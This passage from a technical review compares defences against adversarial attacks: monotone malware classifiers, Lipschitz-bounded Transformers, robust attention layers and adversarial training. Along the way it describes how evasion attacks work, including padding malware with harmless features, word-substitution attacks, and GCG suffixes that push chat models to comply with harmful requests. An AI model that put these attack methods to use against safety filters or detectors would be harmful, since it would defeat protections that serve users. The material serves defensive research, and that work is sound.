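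In one early test on Android apps, the constraint reduced accuracy much less. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) used DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. The attacker could switch on any feature drawn from an app's manifest, the file that declares what the app contains and which permissions it needs. This attack succeeded on 96.7% of malware against an ordinary network and on none against a network with non-negative weights. Both networks missed 6.29% of the malware when not under attack, but the constraint raised the share of harmless apps flagged from 0.21% to 0.75%.

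Kouzemtchenko then tried to recover some accuracy with a soft constraint, a penalty on negative weights during training. The best network trained this way did worse than the hard-constrained one on every measure. He suspected that small negative weights drew only a small penalty and that later layers multiplied them by large positive ones. Moving the penalty elsewhere in the network did not help much.

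### Monotone classifiers in Microsoft's antivirus service

Inspired by Incer and colleagues, Microsoft added its first monotone classifiers to its antivirus service in late 2018. They were linear classifiers with non-negative weights, like the one in the table of four features. Microsoft later had three monotone classifiers running. As it had expected, they caught less malware overall than its unconstrained classifiers, so it ran both kinds and combined the results. One of the monotone classifiers protected about 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other classifier caught.

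This is good evidence that a monotone classifier is useful as one of several. It does not show how often padding attacks happen, because Microsoft does not say how much of that malware contained padding. The guarantee extends to the combined verdict only if the monotone classifier can block a file by itself. Otherwise, padding can lower the scores of the unconstrained classifiers, and the combined score can fall with them.

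Fleshman and colleagues instead suggested using an unconstrained model by default and switching to a monotone one when there are signs of an attack. This would preserve performance on clean inputs, but the defence would then depend on detecting the attack.

### Two propositions about robust detectors

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) explain how robustness and monotonicity are related. They first order programs instead of features. Program $P$ ranks at or below program $P'$, written $P \preceq P'$, if the attacker can turn $P$ into $P'$ with the changes available to them. A detector is robust if none of these changes can turn its verdict from malicious to benign.

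Their first proposition says that two conditions together are enough for robustness. Let $\phi$ be the function that extracts features from a program, and $f$ the classifier that scores them. If the attacker's changes never lower a feature and the classifier is monotone, then

$$P \preceq P' \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(P) \le \phi(P') \;\Rightarrow\; f(\phi(P)) \le f(\phi(P')),$$

so a program that scored above the threshold stays above it.

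A designer can easily meet the second condition while failing the first. Many detectors use histograms, which record each character's share of a file's text. Suppose 10 of a file's 100 readable characters are percent signs. If the attacker adds 100 other characters, the percent signs' share falls from 10% to 5%, although nothing has been removed. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes such histograms.

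Conversely, the second proposition is that every robust detector can be written as a monotone one after a suitable change of features. The simplest such change makes the detector's own verdict the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. Because the detector is robust, the attacker cannot turn a 1 into a 0. A classifier that returns this feature is monotone and gives the same verdicts as the original detector. Gimenez and colleagues' proof uses a similar idea, but sorts feature vectors by the detector's score.

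In principle, requiring a detector to be monotone need not reduce accuracy any more than requiring it to be robust does, because if an accurate robust detector exists, so does an equally accurate monotone one that uses the right features. But the proposition does not help us find those features, because its construction requires already having the robust detector.

### Monotonicity with the wrong features

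Gimenez and colleagues tried to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. Their design, ERDALT, puts a linear layer in front of a monotone network. Suppose an attacker replaces a call to the Windows function CreateFile with an equivalent call to CreateFileEx. The count of the first falls by 1 and the count of the second rises by 1, so the change in the features is $\delta = (-1, 1)$. If the linear layer $L$ adds the two counts, the resulting feature does not change.

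Training pushes the layer to satisfy $L\delta \ge 0$ for every change that appears in the examples. Because the layer is linear, the effects of several changes add up, so no sequence of these changes can lower the new features either. This would prove robustness if the examples included every change the attacker could make. The experiment used 1,033 attacked files, so Gimenez and colleagues call the result only "empirically" robust.

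They tested the two parts of the design separately and together, using EMBER features. They ran eight attacks on each version, using 200 malicious files that that version had correctly flagged. The last column below gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Learned linear layer | Monotone network | Files that withstood every attack | AUC |
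|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 82.0% | 91.6% |
| No | Yes | 71.5% | 87.4% |
| Yes | No | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 96.0% | 93.0% |

Monotonicity alone made the network less accurate and easier to attack, probably because the attacker could lower some of the EMBER features and a monotone network can only treat high values as evidence of malware. But the 10.5-point gap is a difference of about 21 files out of 200. With boosted trees, the constraint lowered the figure only from 75.0% to 73.5%, or three files. It is therefore safer to conclude that monotonicity did not help with these features than that it reliably does harm.

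Most of the improvement came from choosing better features. The learned layer raised the figure to 91.0% without any monotonicity constraint. In another test, Gimenez and colleagues kept only the EMBER features that no attack in their examples had lowered. An ordinary random forest, in which many decision trees vote, then withstood every attack with an AUC of 95.2%.

They also picked 40 features by hand that an attacker without the source code would find hard to lower. Using these features, an ordinary network and a monotone network both withstood every attack tested, but the AUC was 89.9% for the ordinary network and only 69.0% for the monotone one. The monotone network's advantage is that the proof also covers attacks nobody has tried, as long as they do not lower any of the 40 features.

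### Max-pooling and the cost of monotonicity

Herzog and colleagues looked for a monotone detector that would lose less accuracy. Android detectors usually describe an app by a set of strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. The first layer of an ordinary network has a vector of weights for each string and adds up the vectors of the strings present, so harmless strings can cancel the evidence from malicious ones. Their detector, MalSets, takes the maximum of these vectors instead of the sum.

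A ready-made text encoder first turns each string into a vector, so the detector can use strings that never occurred in training. A small network then turns each of these vectors into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest number that any string produced, a step known as max-pooling. The last layer, or head, multiplies these maxima by non-negative weights and adds them up:

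$$r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad f(S) = \sum_j w_j\, r_j(S) + b, \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

Here $S$ is the set of strings in the app, and $\phi_j(s)$ is the number that the encoder and small network produce for string $s$ at position $j$. Herzog and colleagues, like Cooper and colleagues, use softplus to keep the head's weights nonnegative.

With two positions instead of 200, if one string gives (3, 0) and another gives (1, 2), the maxima are (3, 2). If the attacker adds a harmless string that gives (−1, 1), the maxima do not change. A string that gives (0, 4) would raise them to (3, 4). With sums, the original total would be (4, 2), and adding (−1, 1) would lower the first entry to 3.

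Adding a string to the set cannot lower the maximum, whatever number the string produces. The small network can therefore have weights of either sign, and only the head needs the constraint. This gives the detector more freedom in judging each string, although a harmless string still cannot count in an app's favour.

The test used 224,965 apps from the Google Play store. Herzog and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured performance from July 2022 to December 2024. The attackers could insert up to 100 pieces of code taken from harmless apps. A white-box attack got 64.4% of detected malware past one of the earlier detectors that had no monotonicity constraint, and at least 95.7% past each of the others. No attack got any malware past the monotone detectors.

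The loss in detection performance varied widely. The table gives F1 scores on clean apps. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector would score 100.

| Detector | F1 without constraint | F1 with constraint | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets design, 10,000 strings | 42.9 | 35.0 | 18.4% |
| MalSets, all strings | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% |
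| Linear classifier | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% |
| Network with two hidden layers | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% |

Even with the constraint, MalSets scored higher than ten of the twelve earlier detectors in the comparison. The loss depends on the architecture as well as the constraint, and was largest for the ordinary network, where every weight had to be non-negative.

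That network has the same basic design as the one Kouzemtchenko tested in 2018, but the constraint reduced performance much less in his test. If his test set had the same share of malware as the whole DREBIN collection, his figures would imply a fall in F1 of only about 6%. He used all 545,333 DREBIN features where Herzog and colleagues used 10,000, but this probably explains little of the difference, because moving to 100,000 features raised their constrained network's F1 only from 13.1 to 16.7. The data are a more likely explanation, because Herzog and colleagues tested on apps that appeared after the initial training period, while Kouzemtchenko doesn't mention separating his apps by date. Detectors tend to look better when a test ignores the order in which apps appeared.

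Regular retraining is a serious alternative to the constraint. In a further test, attacked malware was returned to the pool of apps that supplied each detector's monthly training examples. The unconstrained version of MalSets then reached an F1 of 36.7, not far below the monotone version's 38.4, though attacks still succeeded on 24.5% of the malware it detected. When the attacker also tried to keep the modified apps from being picked for labelling, the unconstrained version's F1 fell to 30.3, while the monotone version's stayed at 38.4.

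### Constraining only part of a network

Fleshman and colleagues argued that a neural network needs the constraint only in its final layer, if the inputs to that layer are never negative. Herzog and colleagues tested this on the network with two hidden layers. When only the final layer's weights were constrained to be non-negative, the white-box attack still succeeded on 100% of detected malware, and F1 fell from 37.5 to 17.5.

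A single hidden unit can show the problem. Let $h = \max(0,\, 3x_1 - 2x_2)$, where $x_1$ is a suspicious feature and $x_2$ a harmless one, and let the output be $h$. The final weight is 1 and the input to the final layer is never negative, as Fleshman and colleagues required. Yet adding the harmless feature lowers the output from 3 to 1, because its weight in the earlier layer is negative.

Kargarnovin and colleagues found that the choice of which layers to constrain matters greatly. Their detector, Mal2GCN, works from a graph of which functions in a program call which others. Its graph layers combine information from connected functions, and its classifier layers turn the result into a score. They tested it on the same 2,000 variants that had evaded MalConv.

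| Layers with non-negative weights | Modified malware detected |
|---|---|
| None | 40.05% |
| Classifier layers only | 8.55% |
| Graph layers only | 98.85% |
| Both | 100% |

With both constraints, clean accuracy fell only from 97.44% to 96.41%. But all the variants came from one program, and the proof covers only code added inside existing functions. Mal2GCN averages over all the functions in a program, so an attacker might still lower the score by adding many new functions that contain nothing suspicious.

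MalSets can leave most of its weights unconstrained because max-pooling ensures that added strings never lower an input to the head. The network with two hidden layers has no such protection below its output layer. The guarantee holds only if every step between the attacker's change and the output preserves order. In Cooper and colleagues' Transformer, attention and normalization can reverse that order before or after the constrained feed-forward layers, so the guarantee against additive attacks does not apply to their model. The constraint might still make attacks less successful in practice, as it did in Mal2GCN's graph layers, but the result for Mal2GCN's classifier layers shows that a partial constraint can also make a model easier to attack.

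## The case for other defences: bounded sensitivity, robust attention and adversarial training

Cooper and colleagues' constraint controls the direction in which a feed-forward layer's output can move but not how far it moves, and it does not apply to attention. Some other defences limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly, and others alter attention so that a few changed words have less influence. Adversarial training keeps the architecture unchanged and trains the model on attacked inputs.

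### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound is a limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A function $f$ has a bound of $K$ if, for every pair of inputs,

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le K\,\|x - x'\|,$$

where the double bars stand for the size of a vector. The function $1000x$ is monotone but has no bound below 1000, while $-x$ has a bound of 1 but is not monotone. Monotonicity therefore rules out even the smallest reversal, whereas a Lipschitz bound allows reversals but keeps them in proportion to the change in the input.

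Such a bound can be used to prove that small attacks fail. Suppose a spam filter gives a message a score of 6 for "spam" and 2 for "legitimate", and neither score can change by more than 10 times the size of the change to the input. A change of size $r$ can then move each score by at most $10r$, so it can narrow the gap of 4 by at most $20r$. No change smaller than 0.2 can alter the classification, even if the attacker knows every weight. The proof covers replacing and deleting material as well as adding it, but only when the change is small, whereas the proof for monotone malware detectors allows any amount of padding.

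Designers usually get a bound for a whole network by limiting each weight matrix. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

triples the length of (1, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so its spectral norm is 3. The activation $\max(0, z)$ never moves two points further apart, so a layer with this matrix has a Lipschitz bound of 3. The bounds of successive layers multiply. Two such layers have a bound of 9, and twelve have a bound of 531,441. The true limit may be much lower, because the direction that one layer stretches most is often not the direction that the next one stretches most.

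Spectral normalization, the best-known way to limit the spectral norm, divides the whole matrix by that norm. In the example, this turns the stretches of 3 and 1 into 1 and 1/3. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more selective method that lowers only the stretches above the limit, which would give 1 and 1. Every training step can push the weights past the limit, so the method has to pull them back each time. This is easier with Muon, a recent training algorithm whose updates have a known maximum size. In the paper's tests on small models, standard methods of limiting the weights reached both a lower loss and a lower Lipschitz bound with Muon than with AdamW, the usual training algorithm.

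### Lipschitz bounds for Transformers

Limiting the weights is not enough in a Transformer. Ordinary attention has no overall Lipschitz bound, because it computes its weights from products of the inputs, and these products can grow without limit. Newhouse and colleagues scaled the products down more strongly than usual and removed normalization. They also changed the residual connections. Adding a layer's output to its input can double a difference even if the layer has a bound of 1, so twelve layers could multiply it by 4,096. In a network of $N$ layers, they used a weighted average instead:

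$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{layer}(x).$$

This has a bound of 1 whenever the layer does.

They measure the distance between two texts by the largest change in any one token's vector, so changing every word slightly counts no more than changing one word slightly. But replacing a word is often a larger change. The model limits each token's initial vector to a size of 1, so a replacement can move the input by up to 2, and a bound of 10 then lets the output move by up to 20. The guarantee is most useful when words are replaced with synonyms that have similar vectors. Inserting a trigger phrase at the start of a text can count as a large change, because it moves every later word to a different position.

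They trained a Transformer with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy here is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly from the preceding text.

| Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

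The model with a bound of 10 lost nearly half the baseline's accuracy. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and a bound of $10^{264}$. In the spam example, a bound that large would shrink the guaranteed distance from 0.2 to $2 \times 10^{-264}$, which is too small to offer any protection.

The bound describes a worst case that the model may never come near. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the bound of $10^{264}$ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The constrained model might therefore be much less sensitive than the baseline, but the bound does not guarantee this. A small bound hurt performance far less on an easier task. A Transformer with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than a larger public baseline's, although Newhouse and colleagues warn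 that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

The paper's evidence on attacks comes from image classifiers. It compares two small networks that both classified about 45% of clean photographs correctly, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. On 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the attacker made larger changes. Its confidence in the correct class started lower but fell more slowly. This supports the idea that lower bounds help, but the two networks also used different training algorithms, and the guarantee fits small changes to pixels better than changes to words.

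The poor accuracy at a bound of 10 could mean that Transformers with small bounds cannot represent the functions that language requires. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, prove a result that narrows down this possibility. Their feed-forward layers have the form

$$F(x) = x - \tau W^\top \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le \frac{2}{\|W\|^2},$$

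where $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm and $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$. With a single input and a single weight $w$, the slope is 1 when the hidden unit is off and $1 - \tau w^2$ when it is on, so it always lies between −1 and 1. For $w = 1$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 2$, the layer turns 1 into −1 and 3 into −3. It reverses their order, which a monotone layer could not do, but it does not move them further apart.

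Furuya and colleagues build attention on the same principle. They prove that, for inputs within a limited range, Transformers made of these layers can approximate any function that has a bound of 1 in the token being processed and some finite bound in the surrounding text. The result does not depend on the number of tokens. But it does not show that predicting text is a function of this kind. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" should often change an answer completely, and if the two words have similar vectors, an accurate model needs a large bound. The theorem also does not show that training would find the right weights. The loss of accuracy in Newhouse and colleagues' work could therefore be due to the task, the training or their particular architecture.

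### Combining a Lipschitz bound with monotonicity

A Lipschitz bound can also produce monotonicity without non-negative weights. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start with a network $g$ whose slope in every input lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. They then add $\lambda$ times each input that should never lower the output:

$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in S} x_i,$$

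where $S$ is the set of those inputs. If $\lambda = 1$ and $g$ has a slope of −0.8 in one of them, $f$ has a slope of 0.2. In general, the slope of $f$ in each of these inputs lies between 0 and $2\lambda$. The weights inside $g$ can have either sign, so features can offset each other there, but the total effect of raising an input in $S$ is never negative. The network also has a Lipschitz bound, which a network with non-negative weights need not have.

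The construction depends on how one measures the size of a change. Nolte and colleagues add up the absolute changes in all the inputs, so each slope of $g$ can independently take any value between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. With straight-line distance, a steep slope in one input would limit the slopes in the rest. The function $f$ could not then be flat in two inputs at once, because that would require $g$ to have a slope of $-\lambda$ in both. The same three researchers introduced the construction in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021).

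The usual activation, $\max(0, z)$, is flat for negative numbers, and a network with limited weights cannot make up for the slope lost there. Nolte and colleagues instead use an activation that sorts the numbers within small groups, for example turning (5, 1) into (1, 5), which does not shrink the differences between them.

The researchers tested the design on six public datasets, mostly tables of features. It predicted reoffending with 69.3% accuracy using 37 parameters, while an earlier monotone network reached 68.8% with 23,112. For chest X-rays, the accuracies were 70.0% and 66.3%. It did slightly worse than the earlier network at predicting how many comments a blog post would receive, until they removed some features. All these comparisons were with other monotone models, so they do not measure how much monotonicity reduces performance.

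The LHCb experiment at CERN uses the design to decide in real time which particle collisions to record. Physicists there want the network to rate particles as more interesting, never less, the further they travel before decaying. In a test on simulated collisions, an unconstrained network wrongly rejected some of the longest-lived particles. Monotone models corrected this but caught a few percent fewer of the wanted particles overall.

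This construction would be hard to apply to a whole Transformer. If the network needed a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$ to be accurate, $\lambda$ would have to be that large too, and the added term would be far larger than everything else. A single feed-forward layer is a more realistic target. Cooper and colleagues' proof requires only that $g$ be monotone, so a network of this kind could replace the one with non-negative weights and make their layer more flexible.

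### Reducing the influence of unusual tokens

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, concentrate on the weighted average that attention computes. With attention weights $a_j$ and vectors $v_j$, this is the vector $z$ that minimizes

$$\sum_j a_j \,\|v_j - z\|^2.$$

Squaring the distances gives a single distant vector a lot of influence. Hou and colleagues replace the square with a penalty that stops growing beyond a distance $\gamma$. To apply it, their layer first computes the ordinary average and measures the distance $r_j$ from each vector to it. It then multiplies each attention weight by

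$$\max\!\left(\frac{1}{r_j} - \frac{1}{\gamma},\; 0\right)$$

and computes the average again. The layer usually repeats this about three times.

Suppose attention gives equal weight to four words with the values 1, 2, 2 and 3, whose average is 2. An attacker replaces one word, changing its value from 2 to 10 and raising the ordinary average to 4. The values 1, 2, 3 and 10 are now at distances of 3, 2, 1 and 6 from the average. With $\gamma = 4$, their multipliers are about 0.08, 0.25, 0.75 and 0, so the altered word drops out and the new average is 2.6. A second round lowers it to 2.5.

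Developers can insert this layer into an existing model without retraining it. However, Hou and colleagues prove only that each round does not increase the total penalty, which does not guarantee that the model's answer will stay the same under attack. An attacker can look for words whose vectors stay close to the others, or change so many words that the average itself moves. The layer also cannot distinguish an attacker's word from a legitimate one with an unusual vector. If "not" has such a vector in some sentence, the layer will reduce its influence.

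The first tests used BERT, a model with 110 million parameters, to sort news stories by topic. TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with near-synonyms until the classification changes, cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 19.7%. With the new layer, accuracy under attack was 37.8% after three rounds of reweighting and 39.2% after five. Accuracy without an attack fell to 93.2% with three rounds and 93.6% with five, and the average running time rose from 6.1 milliseconds to 14.3 and 19.9. The gain in accuracy under attack was much smaller in some other tests. For the related model RoBERTa, accuracy under the TextBugger attack, which mixes misspellings with word replacements, rose only from 32.5% to 34.3%.

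The loss of clean accuracy can be larger than Hou and colleagues' main results suggest. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they report that their version of DistilBERT had 63.3% clean accuracy and 28.2% accuracy under attack by TextFooler, compared with 62.5% and 7.9% for the original. But their more detailed results show that the 63.3% and 28.2% come from different values of $\gamma$. The version with 28.2% accuracy under attack had only 56.0% clean accuracy, and the version with 63.3% clean accuracy had only 9.4% under attack.

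They also tested a T5 model with 770 million parameters, a larger relative of the one Cooper and colleagues modified. The model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the attacker changed words in the instructions rather than the reviews. The modification lowered clean accuracy by two points. After three changes, the modified model did slightly worse than the original, but after 12, its accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 29.7% for the original. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the same penalty damaged clean performance too much, so they switched to gentler penalties that leave nearby vectors at full weight.

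In their jailbreak tests, the new layer gave strong protection against transferred attacks but little against a white-box attacker. The attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses gradients to improve the string until the model complies. Strings prepared on the ordinary chat model Vicuna-7B succeeded 91.8% of the time against that model and 1.8% of the time against a version with the new layer. When the attacker ran GCG directly on modified versions, the lowest success rate after 20 queries was 78.6%, compared with 87.4% for ordinary Vicuna. The setting that reached 1.8% was also stricter than any of those tested directly.

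A response counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". A model that refused every request would have scored perfectly, so the low success rate against transferred attacks does not show that the modified Vicuna was still useful.

### Training attention to be less sensitive

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, leave the attention layer as it is and train it to react less to changes in its input. For each number that attention outputs and each number it receives, their method calculates an upper limit on the slope. They add these limits together and include the total in the training loss:

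$$\text{loss} = (1 - \beta)\,\text{task loss} + \beta \sum (\text{slope limits}).$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much the model gives up on the task to reduce its sensitivity.

These limits work like a Lipschitz bound with a separate value for each input. Suppose an output has a slope limit of 0.5 in one input and 0.1 in another. If an attacker changes the first input by 0.2 and the second by 1, the output can change by at most $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.2$. This kind of limit is proven for the output of one attention layer, but it does not on its own prove that the model's final answer stays the same.

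Bouri and colleagues tested the method, which they call ART, on BERT. The model classified IMDB film reviews and, in the QNLI task, decided whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. For each attack, they used 1,000 test examples from each dataset. The table shows accuracy and includes FreeLB++, a form of adversarial training.

| Task and attack | Ordinary BERT | FreeLB++ | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
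| Film reviews, no attack | 92.1% | 93.2% | 91.9% |
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 10.3% | 45.3% | 85.3% |
| Film reviews, BERT-Attack | 5.8% | 40.6% | 72.9% |
| Film reviews, TextBugger | 5.3% | 36.6% | 78.3% |
| QNLI, no attack | 90.6% | 91.1% | 90.7% |
| QNLI, TextFooler | 5.8% | 16.4% | 64.5% |
| QNLI, BERT-Attack | 3.5% | 20.7% | 43.4% |
| QNLI, TextBugger | 10.9% | 30.2% | 42.3% |

ART did much better than FreeLB++ under every attack and lost almost no clean accuracy. Each training pass through the film reviews took 4.52 minutes, compared with 4.48 for ordinary training. If these results hold more widely, ART is a serious alternative to any architectural constraint, because it greatly improves robustness without restricting what the network can represent.

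These results may not apply more widely. Bouri and colleagues tested only classification and leave larger models and text generation to future work. They used standard attacks, none of them designed to exploit ART's weaknesses. They expect ART to help less against attacks that search in several steps, but on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the gain was larger against a two-step attack than against a one-step attack for all three architectures. Two steps is still a light test, since Hou and colleagues used seven in their version of the same attack.

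In one image model, ART cut the total sensitivity of a single attention layer from 833 to 0.04. Attention that hardly responds to its input may be good enough to judge whether a review is positive, since many words in the review indicate the same sentiment. A summary depends on individual names, numbers and negations, so a similar reduction could harm summarisation much more.

### Adversarial training

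Adversarial training works with any architecture. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied it in classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples using the current version of the model and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from clean data. Because each round attacks the latest version, the new examples exploit the model's remaining weaknesses.

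The attack, GCG, added ten tokens to the end of each text. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut its success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Performance on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved. Using a larger model was a less reliable defence. Without adversarial training, GCG succeeded on nearly all film reviews against the smallest model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

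Adversarial training gives no guarantee against attacks the model was not trained on. In Howe and colleagues' tests, models trained against GCG also withstood BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix one token at a time. When the attack tokens appeared 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens appeared at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect any model, which is a serious weakness against trigger phrases placed before a text.

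Adversarial training can be much slower than ordinary training. In Bouri and colleagues' tests, one pass through the film reviews took 49.5 minutes with FreeLB++, about 11 times as long as ordinary training, because the method has to compute an attack at every step. An older version, FreeLB, took 20.4 minutes. But fine-tuning a classifier takes little compute compared with training a language model from scratch. On the spam task, Howe and colleagues used only 0.001% of a model's original training compute for adversarial training. This cut the success rate of GCG from 50% to under 10% when the attacker used a tenth of that amount on each example.

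Attackers can also use more compute. On the spam task, doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. But the balance shifted towards the defender as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if this continues. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured the compute needed to jailbreak chat versions of Qwen 2.5 with up to 7 billion parameters. Its results agree with Howe and colleagues' findings that attackers gain predictably from extra compute and that size alone does not consistently make a model safer.

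For chat models, the loss of helpfulness could matter more than the compute that adversarial training requires. A model trained on many disguised harmful requests might learn to refuse harmless ones that resemble them. Experiments on classifiers cannot reveal this problem because classifiers do not refuse requests. Howe and colleagues also tested chat models, but they did not adversarially train them, and they measured only how often the models answered harmful requests. Their finding that clean performance held up is therefore good evidence for spam filters and content filters, but not for assistants.

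Adversarial training can also be combined with architectural defences. When Hou and colleagues trained BERT on TextFooler's attacks, its accuracy on news stories under that attack rose from 19.7% to 42.1%. Adding their attention layer raised it to 56.8%, with 94.0% accuracy on unaltered text. A monotone model could use adversarial training in the same way.

### Comparing the defences

These defences cannot be ranked using figures from different tests, because the same attack can be stronger or weaker depending on its settings. For example, Hou and colleagues varied how similar TextFooler's replacements had to be to the original words. An undefended ALBERT model had 20.6% accuracy under the default setting and 79.0% under the strictest one, a larger difference than most defences make.

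Even tests that look the same can give different results. FreeLB reached 25.1% accuracy under TextFooler on film reviews in Hou and colleagues' experiments and 29.0% in Bouri and colleagues'. On that task, ProTransformer reached 22.1% and ART 85.3%. The gap is so large that ART is probably stronger there, but only testing both under the same settings could confirm it. The table below therefore lists what researchers have tested without ranking the defences.

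| Defence | What it limits | Attacker | Result under attack | Cost | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone feed-forward layers | Reversals of order within a layer | HotFlip | Attack success 69% → 19% | Slightly lower summary scores | 60 million |
| Lipschitz bound of 10 | Change in output per unit of input | Anyone making small changes to token vectors | Proven limit; no attack on text | Next-token accuracy 39.4% → 21.2% | 145 million |
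| Lipschitz bound plus monotonicity | Reversals and large changes | Anyone making small changes to inputs | Proven limit; no attack on text | A few percent fewer wanted particles caught at LHCb | Up to about 2,200 on public datasets |
| ProTransformer, five rounds | Influence of unusual tokens | TextFooler, news stories | Accuracy 19.7% → 39.2% | Clean accuracy 94.2% → 93.6%; about 3 times the running time | 110 million |
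| ProTransformer, gentler penalty | Influence of unusual tokens | GCG run directly on the model | Attack success 87.4% → 78.6% | Effect on helpfulness not measured | 7 billion |
| ART | Sensitivity of attention | TextFooler, film reviews | Accuracy 10.3% → 85.3% | Clean accuracy 92.1% → 91.9%; about 1% more training time | 110 million |
| Adversarial training, FreeLB++ | Nothing in the architecture | TextFooler, film reviews | Accuracy 10.3% → 45.3% | About 11 times the training time | 110 million |
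| Adversarial training, five rounds against GCG | Nothing in the architecture | GCG, tokens added at the end | Attack success above 90% → below 20% on several tasks | More compute for larger models; little or no clean accuracy | 7.6 million to 11.6 billion |

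## What the summarization experiment measured

Cooper and colleagues tested their monotone layers on one task, summarizing news articles, and one model, T5-small. They compared three versions of the model. The pretrained model is T5-small as its developers released it. The baseline is the same model after fine-tuning, or further training, on summarization. The monotone model received new feed-forward layers and then much the same fine-tuning as the baseline. Comparing it with the baseline shows the effect of the new layers, whereas comparing it with the pretrained model also includes the effect of fine-tuning.

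### Training data

Both fine-tuned models were trained on about 150,000 examples from DialogSum and HighlightSum, which pair conversations with short summaries, and from a collection of scientific abstracts. The training data included no news articles. Cooper and colleagues deliberately left out CNN/DailyMail, the main test set, to see how the models handled a different kind of text. They also tested on XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries.

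The training sets may have overlapped. The *Dataset Card for HighlightSum Corpus* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, describes a public collection of 31,108 dialogues merged from three sources, including DialogSum and SAMSum. If Cooper and colleagues used this collection, the training data included DialogSum twice. It also included SAMSum dialogues, although the paper lists SAMSum as a held-out test set. The paper reports no SAMSum results, so this overlap would not affect any published score.

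### Summary quality

The quality scores are ROUGE scores, which measure how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both summaries in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Police closed the bridge on Monday" and a model writes "Police opened the bridge on Monday". The model's summary reverses the meaning but still scores 83 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, and 60 on ROUGE-2. ROUGE is therefore poor at detecting the semantic reversals that Cooper and colleagues want monotonicity to prevent.

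Each score below is an average over 200 articles, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Test | Pretrained | Baseline | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 | 32.6 (30.9–34.2) | 30.9 (29.4–32.4) | 29.6 (28.0–31.1) |
| CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-2 | 11.9 (10.5–13.4) | 11.5 (10.1–12.8) | 10.6 (9.2–11.9) |
| CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L | 26.6 (25.0–28.1) | 25.0 (23.6–26.4) | 24.2 (22.7–25.6) |
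| XSum, ROUGE-L | 13.3 (12.6–14.1) | 13.3 (12.6–13.9) | 12.9 (12.3–13.6) |

On CNN/DailyMail, the monotone model scored 3.2% below the baseline on ROUGE-L, 4.2% below on ROUGE-1 and 7.8% below on ROUGE-2. On XSum, the gap in ROUGE-L was 3.0%. Cooper and colleagues take the overlapping intervals as a sign that the monotone model is still competitive, but the intervals are wide mainly because the sample is small. The difference in ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail is 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points if we treat the two sets of scores as independent, so the result is compatible with no loss or with a loss of nearly 3 points. Using all 11,490 test articles would have cut the margin to under 0.3 points.

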